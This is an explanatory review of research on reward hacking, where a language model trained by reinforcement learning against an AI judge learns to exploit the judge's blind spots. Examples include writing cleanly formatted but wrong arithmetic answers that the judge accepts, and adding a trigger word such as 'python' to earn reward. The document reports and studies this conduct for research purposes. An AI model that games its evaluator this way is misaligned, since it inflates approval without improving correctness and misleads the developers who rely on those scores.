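# How a language model learns to exploit the errors of the judge that trains it

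## How a model is trained against a judge, and what a blind spot is

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, by learning to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. At that stage, the model continues whatever text it gets and does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system gives each one a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring system is often another language model, and sometimes the same model. Either way, it makes mistakes, and training can raise the scores by exploiting those mistakes, without improving the answers.

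The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. The reward is the number an answer receives, and a judge is a model whose score serves as the reward. A reference-free judge receives the question and the proposed answer, but no correct answer to compare it with. Where an answer key or unit tests exist, developers can use them as a ground-truth check, a test of correctness that does not depend on the judge.

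Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model, a network that outputs a single number, to their choices. In the last step the policy trains to raise that number. The fitting usually assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

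P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The last step normally includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Without it, the policy may drift and exploit weaknesses of the reward model, according to Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which has the same title as Lambert's book.

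Learning from AI feedback replaces the human judges with a language model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the wider field, distinguishes two forms. Developers can collect a language model's preferences and fit a reward model to them, as in RLHF, or they can ask the language model for the reward directly. In Constitutional AI, an early example from the company Anthropic, a model critiques and revises its own answers according to written principles, and an AI evaluator then picks the better of two answers. AI feedback costs less than human feedback, but the reward now approximates another model's approximation of what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reward also inherits that model's blind spots and linguistic biases.

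### Three ways of optimizing against a judge

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest method, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The policy produces N answers to a question, the judge scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger N makes the batch more likely to contain a really good answer, but also more likely to contain one that the judge badly overrates. If each answer has a 1% chance of being badly overrated, a batch of 100 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one such answer. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that a larger N can worsen the exploitation of a flawed reward model.

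Direct preference optimization (DPO) does change the weights. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it to learn from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. With a judge that accepts or rejects, each pair consists of one accepted and one rejected answer to the same question. Training compares the policy with a frozen reference copy, usually the starting model, and computes a margin:

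margin = β × [log(policy's probability of the accepted answer / reference's probability of it) − log(policy's probability of the rejected answer / reference's probability of it)]

Here β sets how closely the policy stays to the reference. The algorithm raises the margin, which makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. It reinforces whatever distinguishes accepted answers from rejected ones, which is ideally correctness, though the formula doesn't require that.

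Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) works on groups of answers. The policy answers the same question several times (16 times in the training that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, for a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek), and each answer's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative one become less likely. Suppose the judge gives an accepted answer 1 and a rejected answer 0. If it accepts 8 of 16 answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of +1 and each rejected answer has an advantage of −1. If it accepts only one, the mean is 0.0625, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and the accepted answer has an advantage of about +3.9. If it accepts all 16, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from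 the question.

The middle case matters most for exploitation. On a hard question the policy may produce no correct answer, so the one accepted answer can easily be wrong, and it then receives the largest push the method can give. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026), a study that trains policies with GRPO against a judge as the only source of reward, makes this point about hard prompts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, makes the more general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

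### Random errors and blind spots

Two numbers describe how a judge errs. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect judge has rates of 100% and 0%.

The rates don't show whether the errors follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. The probability of a systematic error also depends on some other feature of the question or the answer, such as a keyword or a format. A blind spot is a kind of answer that the judge systematically scores wrongly.

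Training works fairly well even when the judge makes random errors. If a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, purely by chance, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.3. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only the difference of 0.5 counts. That is half the difference a perfect judge would give, but it still favours correct answers. The model stops learning only when the two rates are equal, and gets worse when the judge accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

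Results of this kind are weak evidence about blind spots. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of coding models, draws fresh noise each time a question comes up in training, and states that its experiments do not model persistent blind spots. Under fresh noise, a wrong answer that was rewarded by luck will probably fail the next time, so the policy has no consistent error to learn. When the judge has a blind spot, it rewards the same kind of wrong answer repeatedly. The feature that triggers the mistake then predicts reward as reliably as correctness does, and the algorithm reinforces it because it learns only from the rewards.

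Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by planting them in an exact checker for arithmetic problems. Their two small models began with about 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% when the checker was clean. Random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. They then made the checker accept any answer that contained the word "python". Accuracy fell to nearly zero, because the policy learned to write Python-like code and end with an arbitrary number. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the policy opened with it but still did mostly sound arithmetic, so accuracy rose and then stalled below the level reached with the clean checker.

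The checker's initial error rate did not predict the damage well. In another version, the checker accepted wrong answers within a fixed distance above or below the true value. When it accepted them on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policy ended up worse, probably because the reward taught it to over- or underestimate. Blind spots that reject good answers did much less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, but it still had to get the sum right.

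These were simple errors planted in a rule-based checker, and a language model's errors are messier. Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. But the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a model from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

There is also a statistical reason to expect errors from a judge that has tested well. Developers measure its accuracy on an existing collection of answers. Liu and colleagues explain that optimization moves the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates, and these may have been rare or absent in the data used to build and test it. The judge's average accuracy on the old answers can therefore be excellent but a poor predictor of its accuracy on the new ones.

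### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a policy answers 100 questions and gets 20 right. The judge accepts 18 of the 20 correct answers and 52 of the 80 wrong ones. After training, the policy still gets 20 right, but the judge now accepts 72 of the 80 wrong ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20 | 20 |
| Correct answers accepted | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 52 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
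| All answers accepted | 70 | 90 |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 65% | 90% |
| Judge–truth gap | 50 points | 70 points |

The judge–truth gap is the share of answers that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. A developer who watched only the approval rate would see it rise by 20 points, entirely because the judge accepted more wrong answers. The judge need not have changed, because a false-positive rate depends on the answers as well as the judge, and here the answers changed. By the end, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, so its approval no longer indicates whether an answer is correct.

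The general relation is

approval = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

which gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.70 before training and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.90 after it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses this formula, and measured a case very close to the invented one. A small Qwen3 model trained with DPO on its own verdicts about grade-school mathematics problems, in an answer format that suppressed its reasoning and so kept its accuracy low. Approval rose from 72% to 94% and the false-positive rate from 65% to 91%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

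### Degrees of shared origin

In Zhou's experiment the policy and the judge were one model. Policy and judge can also have less in common than that, and the possibilities run roughly from closest to most distant:

- The same weights in the same conversation. The model answers, then grades the answer with its own earlier reasoning still in view.
- The same weights in separate conversations. A second copy sees only the question and the finished answer.
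- The same base model. Policy and judge start from one pretrained model and diverge in later training.
- The same family. One developer builds both, often at different sizes and from similar data, as with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge.
- Overlapping training data. Different developers build the two models, but both learn from much of the same web text, or from text that other models wrote.

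Some shared origin between the policy and its judge is normal even in RLHF, where the preferences come from people. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers often start the reward model from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and add one layer to produce the score. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a closer tie. DeepSeek built the policy on the base version of its model DeepSeek-V3. To train the reward model for helpfulness, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers, four times per pair and in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The reward model also had the policy's architecture. In one run against this helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while the policy's results in programming contests fell, and DeepSeek confined preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. The policy exploited a judge that shared its origin, but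 DeepSeek reports no matching run with an unrelated judge, so the case cannot show that the shared origin was the cause.

### When a reward can be hacked

Reward hacking usually means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It compares a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, the reward that training uses. The pair is hackable if some policy A earns more than some policy B under the proxy but less under the true reward. If no such policies exist, the proxy is unhackable, so raising it can never lower the true reward.

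In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

The main result is that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy and so gives no guidance. This is because a policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. Unless two linear functions increase in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other, and any set that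 contains all the nearby policies includes one that makes this change. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy does not help. If the set of policies is finite, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the designer's proxy is unhackable.

A judge with a blind spot for wrong answers easily fails this test. Under such a judge, a policy with 10 correct answers and 95 accepted ones scores higher than a policy with 20 correct and 90 accepted. The definition requires the true reward to fall, but Zhou also uses the term "reward hacking" when accuracy stays flat, as it did in the experiment with Qwen3. This wider usage suits work on judges better.

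Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. They prove that a bad policy exists, but ordinary training may never reach it. Researchers disagree about whether training against a judge does reach it, and what makes that more likely.

### Four views of the cause

One view is that a judge from the same weights or data as the policy makes the same mistakes, and so approves them. Another is that the judge's task causes the errors, because any model shown a finished answer rates how plausible it looks, wherever the model comes from. A third is that the judge's strength is the deciding factor, so the policy learns to exploit a weak judge early in training and a strong one much later. This is consistent with the overoptimization curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton published in 2023. The most optimistic view is that a model can judge its own answers accurately enough,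 at least under the right conditions, to improve by training on those judgments.

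## The view that a judge with the same origin shares the policy's errors

A judge without an answer key can still compare a proposed answer with the one it would have given. If it learned from the same data as the policy, it probably picked up many of the same falsehoods and faulty shortcuts, so some of the policy's wrong answers will match its own. The judge accepts these answers, training rewards them, and the policy gives them more often. On this view, the policy can exploit the judge without a long search for an unusual weakness, because the answers the judge overrates are the policy's ordinary mistakes, which are present from the first training step. The judge should overrate more of these mistakes when the two models are more closely related.

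### Measuring shared errors

Raw agreement between two models is a poor measure of shared errors, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. If their errors are independent, two models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions, while two with 50% accuracy are both right on only 25%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce. They call their measure CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

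CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An older statistic, error consistency, has the same form but counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. CAPA counts only identical answers. It also uses the models' probabilities as well as their top choices. On a multiple-choice question, observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. The measure averages this over all questions. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has k options, then

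chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The second term assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA has a maximum of 1, and a value of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would.

In a hypothetical example, a policy answers 100 four-option questions and gets 70 right. Two candidate judges also each get 70 right, but one shares many of the policy's errors and the other shares only as many as expected by chance.

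| | Related judge | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 49 |
| Both wrong, same option | 18 | 3 |
| Both wrong, different options | 6 | 6 |
| Only the policy right | 6 | 21 |
| Only the judge right | 6 | 21 |
| Observed agreement | 82% | 52% |
| Chance agreement | 52% | 52% |
| CAPA | 0.625 | 0 |

Suppose that each judge accepts an answer exactly when it matches the judge's own answer. The related judge then accepts 18 of the policy's 30 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 60%, and the independent judge accepts 3, a rate of 10%. The related judge also accepts more of the correct answers (91% against 70%), which is an advantage. But GRPO learns from the difference between a judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, which is 31 points for the related judge and 60 for the independent one. The independent judge therefore gives nearly twice the training signal,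 although the two judges are equally accurate.

### How often real models share errors

Real models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with answers from 71 models, pairs agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

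Common origin accounts for part of this agreement. In the Hugging Face data, after adjusting for accuracy, models from the same developer agreed about 7 points more, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others, which is the rule in the worked example. The error in a model's grade is then

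judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions where both give the same wrong answer − share where only the graded model is right

For the related judge above, this is 18 − 6, or 12 points too high, and for the independent judge it is 3 − 21, or 18 points too low. A model weaker than its judge is seldom right where the judge is wrong, so the first term is larger and the judge overestimates the model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues found this for every judge, and the overestimate was often largest for models from the judge's own provider. Judges underestimated the accuracy of models stronger than themselves, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when it contradicts its own. A policy that became more accurate than its judge during training would therefore lose reward for some of what it had learned.

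These judges only supplied an answer key, but Goel and colleagues tested judges that read the answers. They asked 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 fields, once with multiple-choice options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate the CAPA between each model and each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without a reference answer.

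Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Similar models might be better, so the analysis also held accuracy fixed. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

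Picking a judge from another developer may help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. CAPA rose with accuracy, in line with the result from Kim and colleagues. The essay *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, about search systems that use judges, gives one likely reason, which is that models from different families still learn from much of the same pretraining text. Counting common web text as a shared origin widens the view but makes it harder to test, because every available judge would then share an origin with the policy, and the view would no longer predict that switching families will help.

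### One model as writer and grader

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model's scores drifted away from human ones while it graded its own work. The experiment started with 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of the model scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, a second copy rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. The model was GPT-3.5 in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another. Its weights never changed, so any exploitation had to develop within the conversation. Human annotators scored the essays using the same rubric, three to an essay, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

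With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The judge and the human annotators agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the annotators found that the essays stopped improving after the first rewrite or got worse. With GPT-4, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was smaller, and the human scores were rising again by the end.

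Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and judge were susceptible to the same shortcuts because they were the same model. Their own control counts against this explanation. They had another copy of GPT-3.5, with the same weights as the writer, score each essay without seeing the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones.

How much of the conversation each role could see mattered more. Each saw either one or three of the earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones, more so at three rounds than at one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one role had more text than in the one-round setting. With 23 essays per setting, the experiment could have missed a modest gap. Still, a shared conversation clearly had more effect here than shared weights alone. The experiment never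 used a different model as judge, so it can't show whether the shared weights contributed at all.

### Do models favour their own text?

Many studies have found that a language model asked to choose between two answers tends to prefer the one it wrote. A judge with the same origin as the policy could therefore give the policy undeserved reward for its style, as well as for mistakes they share. But the preferred answer may be better, since a strong model that compares its answers with a weak model's should mostly choose its own.

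Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers could be checked. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders. The objection was largely correct. On mathematics problems that exactly one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right in about 97% of the cases where it preferred its own answer. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but preferred those answers more often over correct ones. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias.

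Even this comparison leaves room for another explanation, because a model that fails a question may also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by keeping the question and the better answer but replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an equally wrong one from another model. If the judge votes for the substitute as often as it voted for its own answer, having written that answer does not explain its votes.

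They reran four earlier studies this way. On average, the judge's general uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, mainly in larger models. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters showed no excess preference for their own inferior answers. The excess was 5 points at 7 billion parameters, 9 at 14 billion and 12 at 32 billion.

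The control is a strict test for favouritism towards one's own text but a weak one for shared errors. When two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, so the substitute may well contain the judge's own mistake. A judge that accepts the substitute as readily as the original could be uncertain, or it could have learned the same error as the models that wrote them. Open-ended tasks have a similar problem. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) compares summaries of news articles, which have no answer key, and uses judges from other families to decide when a model's preference for its own summary is legitimate. If the families share errors, these judges will classify some of the bias as legitimate.

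*Preference Leakage* (2025) measured whether a judge favours models trained on text written by the judge or a related model. The bias score was 23.6% when the judge itself had written the training text, 8.9% when another model in the same series had written it, and 2.8% when the writer was from the same family but a different series. At least for this bias, belonging to the same family matters little unless the models are closely related.

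### From shared errors to exploitation

Nearly all of these results come from judges evaluating answers that nobody had optimized against them. The results support the view about training only if optimization amplifies the errors that the policy and the judge share, and if those errors matter more than the ones common to all judges.

Selecting answers by a judge's verdict is a first step towards optimization. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, with a model proposing answers and a judge accepting or rejecting them. They computed how much accuracy would rise if the model kept trying until the judge accepted an answer. This gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the original accuracy. In the worked example, it would be 8 points with the related judge and 24 with the independent one. In the study,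 gains were likewise smallest when a model checked itself, somewhat larger within a family and largest across families. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

That is the best evidence from outside training for the view, but the comparison is uneven because a strong judge's cross-family average includes many weak models. Their errors may be easier to spot, and their accuracy has more room to rise.

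Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on the labels of smaller ones, without a judge's reward, in 12 pairs and on 15 tasks. The larger model gained less when the pair was more similar, and this relationship was weaker but still present after they allowed for the difference in accuracy. A model therefore seems to learn less from a related teacher. The experiment doesn't show whether a policy exploits a related judge more, and Goel and colleagues state that their correlations do not establish causation. Testing causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

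A direct test would train the same policy against two equally accurate judges, one from its own family and one from another, and then repeat this with a policy from the other family. No published experiment seems designed to make this comparison. The closest is *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), which used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics against judges from several families. Some of those judges happened to be about equally accurate.

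The table gives the results for the policy with half a billion parameters. AUC, measured before training, is the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The last two columns describe the rise in the false-positive rate as a share of the largest possible rise, so 100% would mean the judge accepts every wrong answer.

| Judge | Same family as policy | AUC | Steps to half the possible rise | Rise in steps 101–150 |
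|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes | 0.74 | 19 | 98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 0.76 | 39 | 83% |
| OLMo-2-1B | No | 0.76 | 19 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 0.84 | 26 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.84 | 44 | 67% |
| OLMo-2-7B | No | 0.83 | 25 | 85% |

The Qwen judge matches the OLMo judge among both the weaker three and the stronger three, and the policy takes longer to exploit the Llama judge in each group. If shared origin were the main cause, the Qwen judge should be the worst in both groups. Comparing Qwen only with Llama would have seemed to give good evidence for the view, and comparing it only with OLMo would have seemed to give good evidence against it. A third Qwen2.5 judge, with 7 billion parameters, was the hardest to exploit, but it was also the most accurate.

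These numbers don't rule out a small family effect. The matched judges differ in size, each pairing has only two to four runs, and Wang did not aim to compare families at equal accuracy. The experiment also included no Llama or OLMo policy, so the Llama judges may be harder for any policy to exploit, whatever its family.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained policies from two model families, Qwen and Llama. A policy earned 1 point for an answer that the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". A strict Qwen judge wrongly rejected most correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, and the policies learned to stop answering such questions. After training, the Llama policy, which was unrelated to the judge, declined to name 98% of the capitals it had known, and the Qwen policy 82%.

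This is the opposite of what the view predicts, but it doesn't clearly refute the view. Llama lost more than Qwen under the other judges as well, so the difference probably comes from the policy. The error is also a wrongful rejection, whereas the view mainly concerns mistakes that a judge approves. The agreement among the judges is stronger evidence. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three judges from other developers also rejected it 76–88% of the time, so an unrelated judge would have offered little protection. Zhou likewise found that when a Qwen model trained on its own verdicts, the wrong answers it learned also won more approval from Llama and Gemma judges.

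In one set of experiments, a close relation between policy and judge even helped. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained a policy, Tulu 3 8B, against 17 reward models with PPO, the method from which GRPO derives, and tested the results on nine tasks. Reward models that started from a different model than the policy did much worse, and some with top benchmark scores often brought no improvement. Yet the difference in origin was small. One of these reward models, for example, was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares its base model with Tulu 3, and all 17 used the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens).

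The experiments measured the quality of the trained policy, not the gap between the judge's scores and the truth, so a related reward model may have shared the policy's errors and still produced a better policy. It had probably learned to score text similar to the policy's output. A developer who switches to an unrelated judge to avoid shared errors could therefore lose more from the poor fit than they gain from its independence.

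## The view that any judge shown an answer rates how plausible it looks

A reference-free judge can compare a finished answer with its own, or it can look for features that correct answers usually have, such as orderly steps, numbers taken from the question and a confident conclusion. Zhou argues that judges of every model family rely mostly on these features, because a model that reads an answer before forming its own tends to agree with it, an effect Zhou calls anchoring. A policy trained against such a judge learns to write wrong answers that look right. If the weakness comes from the judge's task, switching to a judge unrelated to the policy would help little.

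The two views lead to different predictions about questions the judge can solve. If shared errors are the cause, the judge approves mainly the wrong answers it would have given itself, whereas anchoring would also lead it to approve wrong answers to questions it would have got right.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) documented this kind of anchoring in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4 judge two weaker models' answers to ten mathematics questions, showing the answers in both orders. GPT-4 approved a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials, and some of the problems it misjudged were elementary ones it could solve on its own. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6, but it often repeated the mistake from the answer it was grading. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem separately and the researchers added that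 solution to the judge's prompt.

Newer judges also call too many answers correct. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven judges from four families on answers written by one Mistral and two Llama models. The judges reasoned step by step before each verdict. On MMLU-Pro, all eleven called too many answers correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% when judging wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. Judges may have been more lenient toward answers from their own model family. The excess was 20 to 22 points for Mistral Large 2, Mistral Medium 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 11 to 17 for the Gemini and Gemma judges, which shared no family with the models that wrote the answers.

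### Training a model on its own verdicts

None of those answers came from a policy trained against the judge, but Zhou's experiment with Qwen3, introduced earlier, includes that training. It uses self-play, so copies of one model both write and judge the answers. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems, then scored each answer between 0 and 1 without an answer key. Answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as accepted. DPO then trained the policy on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Each run had two rounds, and Zhou repeated the run three times.

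Zhou switched off the policy's reasoning mode and let it reply only with a final answer and a trace of its working in a fixed format. Qwen3 models get 76–88% of these problems right when they can reason at length, but the 4-billion-parameter model got only 21% right in this format. Zhou imposed these limits to leave the policy many wrong answers that it could make look more plausible, while keeping the task and the judge the same.

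A hidden check measured real accuracy by comparing the policy's final answers on 1,319 other problems with the known solutions. Those solutions never appeared in a prompt or affected the training. As reported earlier, approval rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. In longer runs of five rounds, approval stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

Since the policy and the judge were the same model, the judge might simply have become more lenient. Zhou ruled this out by having the untrained model score the answers from before and after training. On a 128-question subset, the untrained model's false-positive rate was 0.65 for the earlier answers and 0.89 for the later ones. In the same test with larger Qwen3 models, the rate rose from 0.44 to 0.93 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.60 to 0.89 at 14 billion. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the policy was making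 its errors more acceptable to a fixed judge. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it accepted before, and they were cleanly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

In a control run, Zhou kept the data and the algorithm but rewarded answers that matched the known solution. The gap between the judge's approval rate and accuracy changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by 3 points. In the comparable run with the judge's reward, approval rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat, so the judge's reward caused the inflated approval. The control also shows that accuracy could rise only a little in so short a training run, even with a perfect reward. Wang ran a similar control with GRPO, and the smaller of two policies gained no detectable accuracy from correct rewards. Flat accuracy in these experiments is therefore weak evidence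 that the judge prevented learning, and the rise in the false-positive rate is the stronger result.

### How large the gap can get

Subtracting accuracy from both sides of the earlier formula for approval gives the judge–truth gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate)

The gap is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are correct but rejected. Before training, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 0.209, a false-positive rate of 0.651 and a true-positive rate of 0.964, so its gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.507. After training, the gap averaged 0.735. More than two thirds of the final gap therefore existed before training, which added the other 23 points.

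A false-positive rate cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. Zhou compares this ceiling, calculated from the accuracy before training, with the gap measured after it:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
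| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The gap came close to the ceiling only where accuracy was low. On the factual questions, the gap was negative because the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones. A hard benchmark doesn't imply a large gap. On difficult competition problems, Qwen3-4B with reasoning got 64% right, and its gap before training was only 9 points.

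Zhou describes the ceiling as falsifiable, but it can't be exceeded when calculated from current accuracy, because approval can't exceed 100%. The version in the table uses starting accuracy, so it can fail if training lowers accuracy, as sometimes happened in Wang's experiments. When the half-billion-parameter policy trained against the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02 and the judge came to accept nearly every answer. The gap between approval and accuracy reached 0.98, above the 0.67 that the starting accuracy would have allowed. The ceiling doesn't depend on what causes the false positives, so it explains why weak policies are more exposed but isn't evidence for anchoring over shared errors.

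Zhou also proposes calculating a risk score before training by multiplying the starting false-positive rate by 1 − accuracy. This risk score ranked the settings in the right order, but it is also the first term of the gap before training, so it mostly predicts that the settings with large gaps had large gaps from the start. For example, Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and self-play inflated its scores less.

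The main experiment lowered accuracy artificially, but a model can have the same problem without that. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning freely, solved only 30% of a set of recent programming problems, and when it judged its own programs, it accepted 45% of the wrong ones. Zhou then applied best-of-N sampling and checked the chosen programs with hidden unit tests. Letting the judge pick from 16 programs per problem instead of one widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The judge's instructions also had a large effect. On the same pool of programs, a Llama judge approved about 11 points too few of its selected programs with a strict prompt and 72 points too many with a lenient one. A judge that checked the programs shouldn't be so sensitive to wording.

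### Whether other judges fall for the same answers

If the policy had learned to exploit errors specific to its own weights, an unrelated judge should have rejected its new answers about as often as its old ones. Zhou had four other judges score Qwen3-4B's answers from before and after self-play. The table below shows the false-positive rates from one of the three runs, and its last column gives the rise as a share of the largest possible rise.

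| Judge | Before training | After training | Share of possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 0.651 | 0.906 | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.833 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 | 17% |

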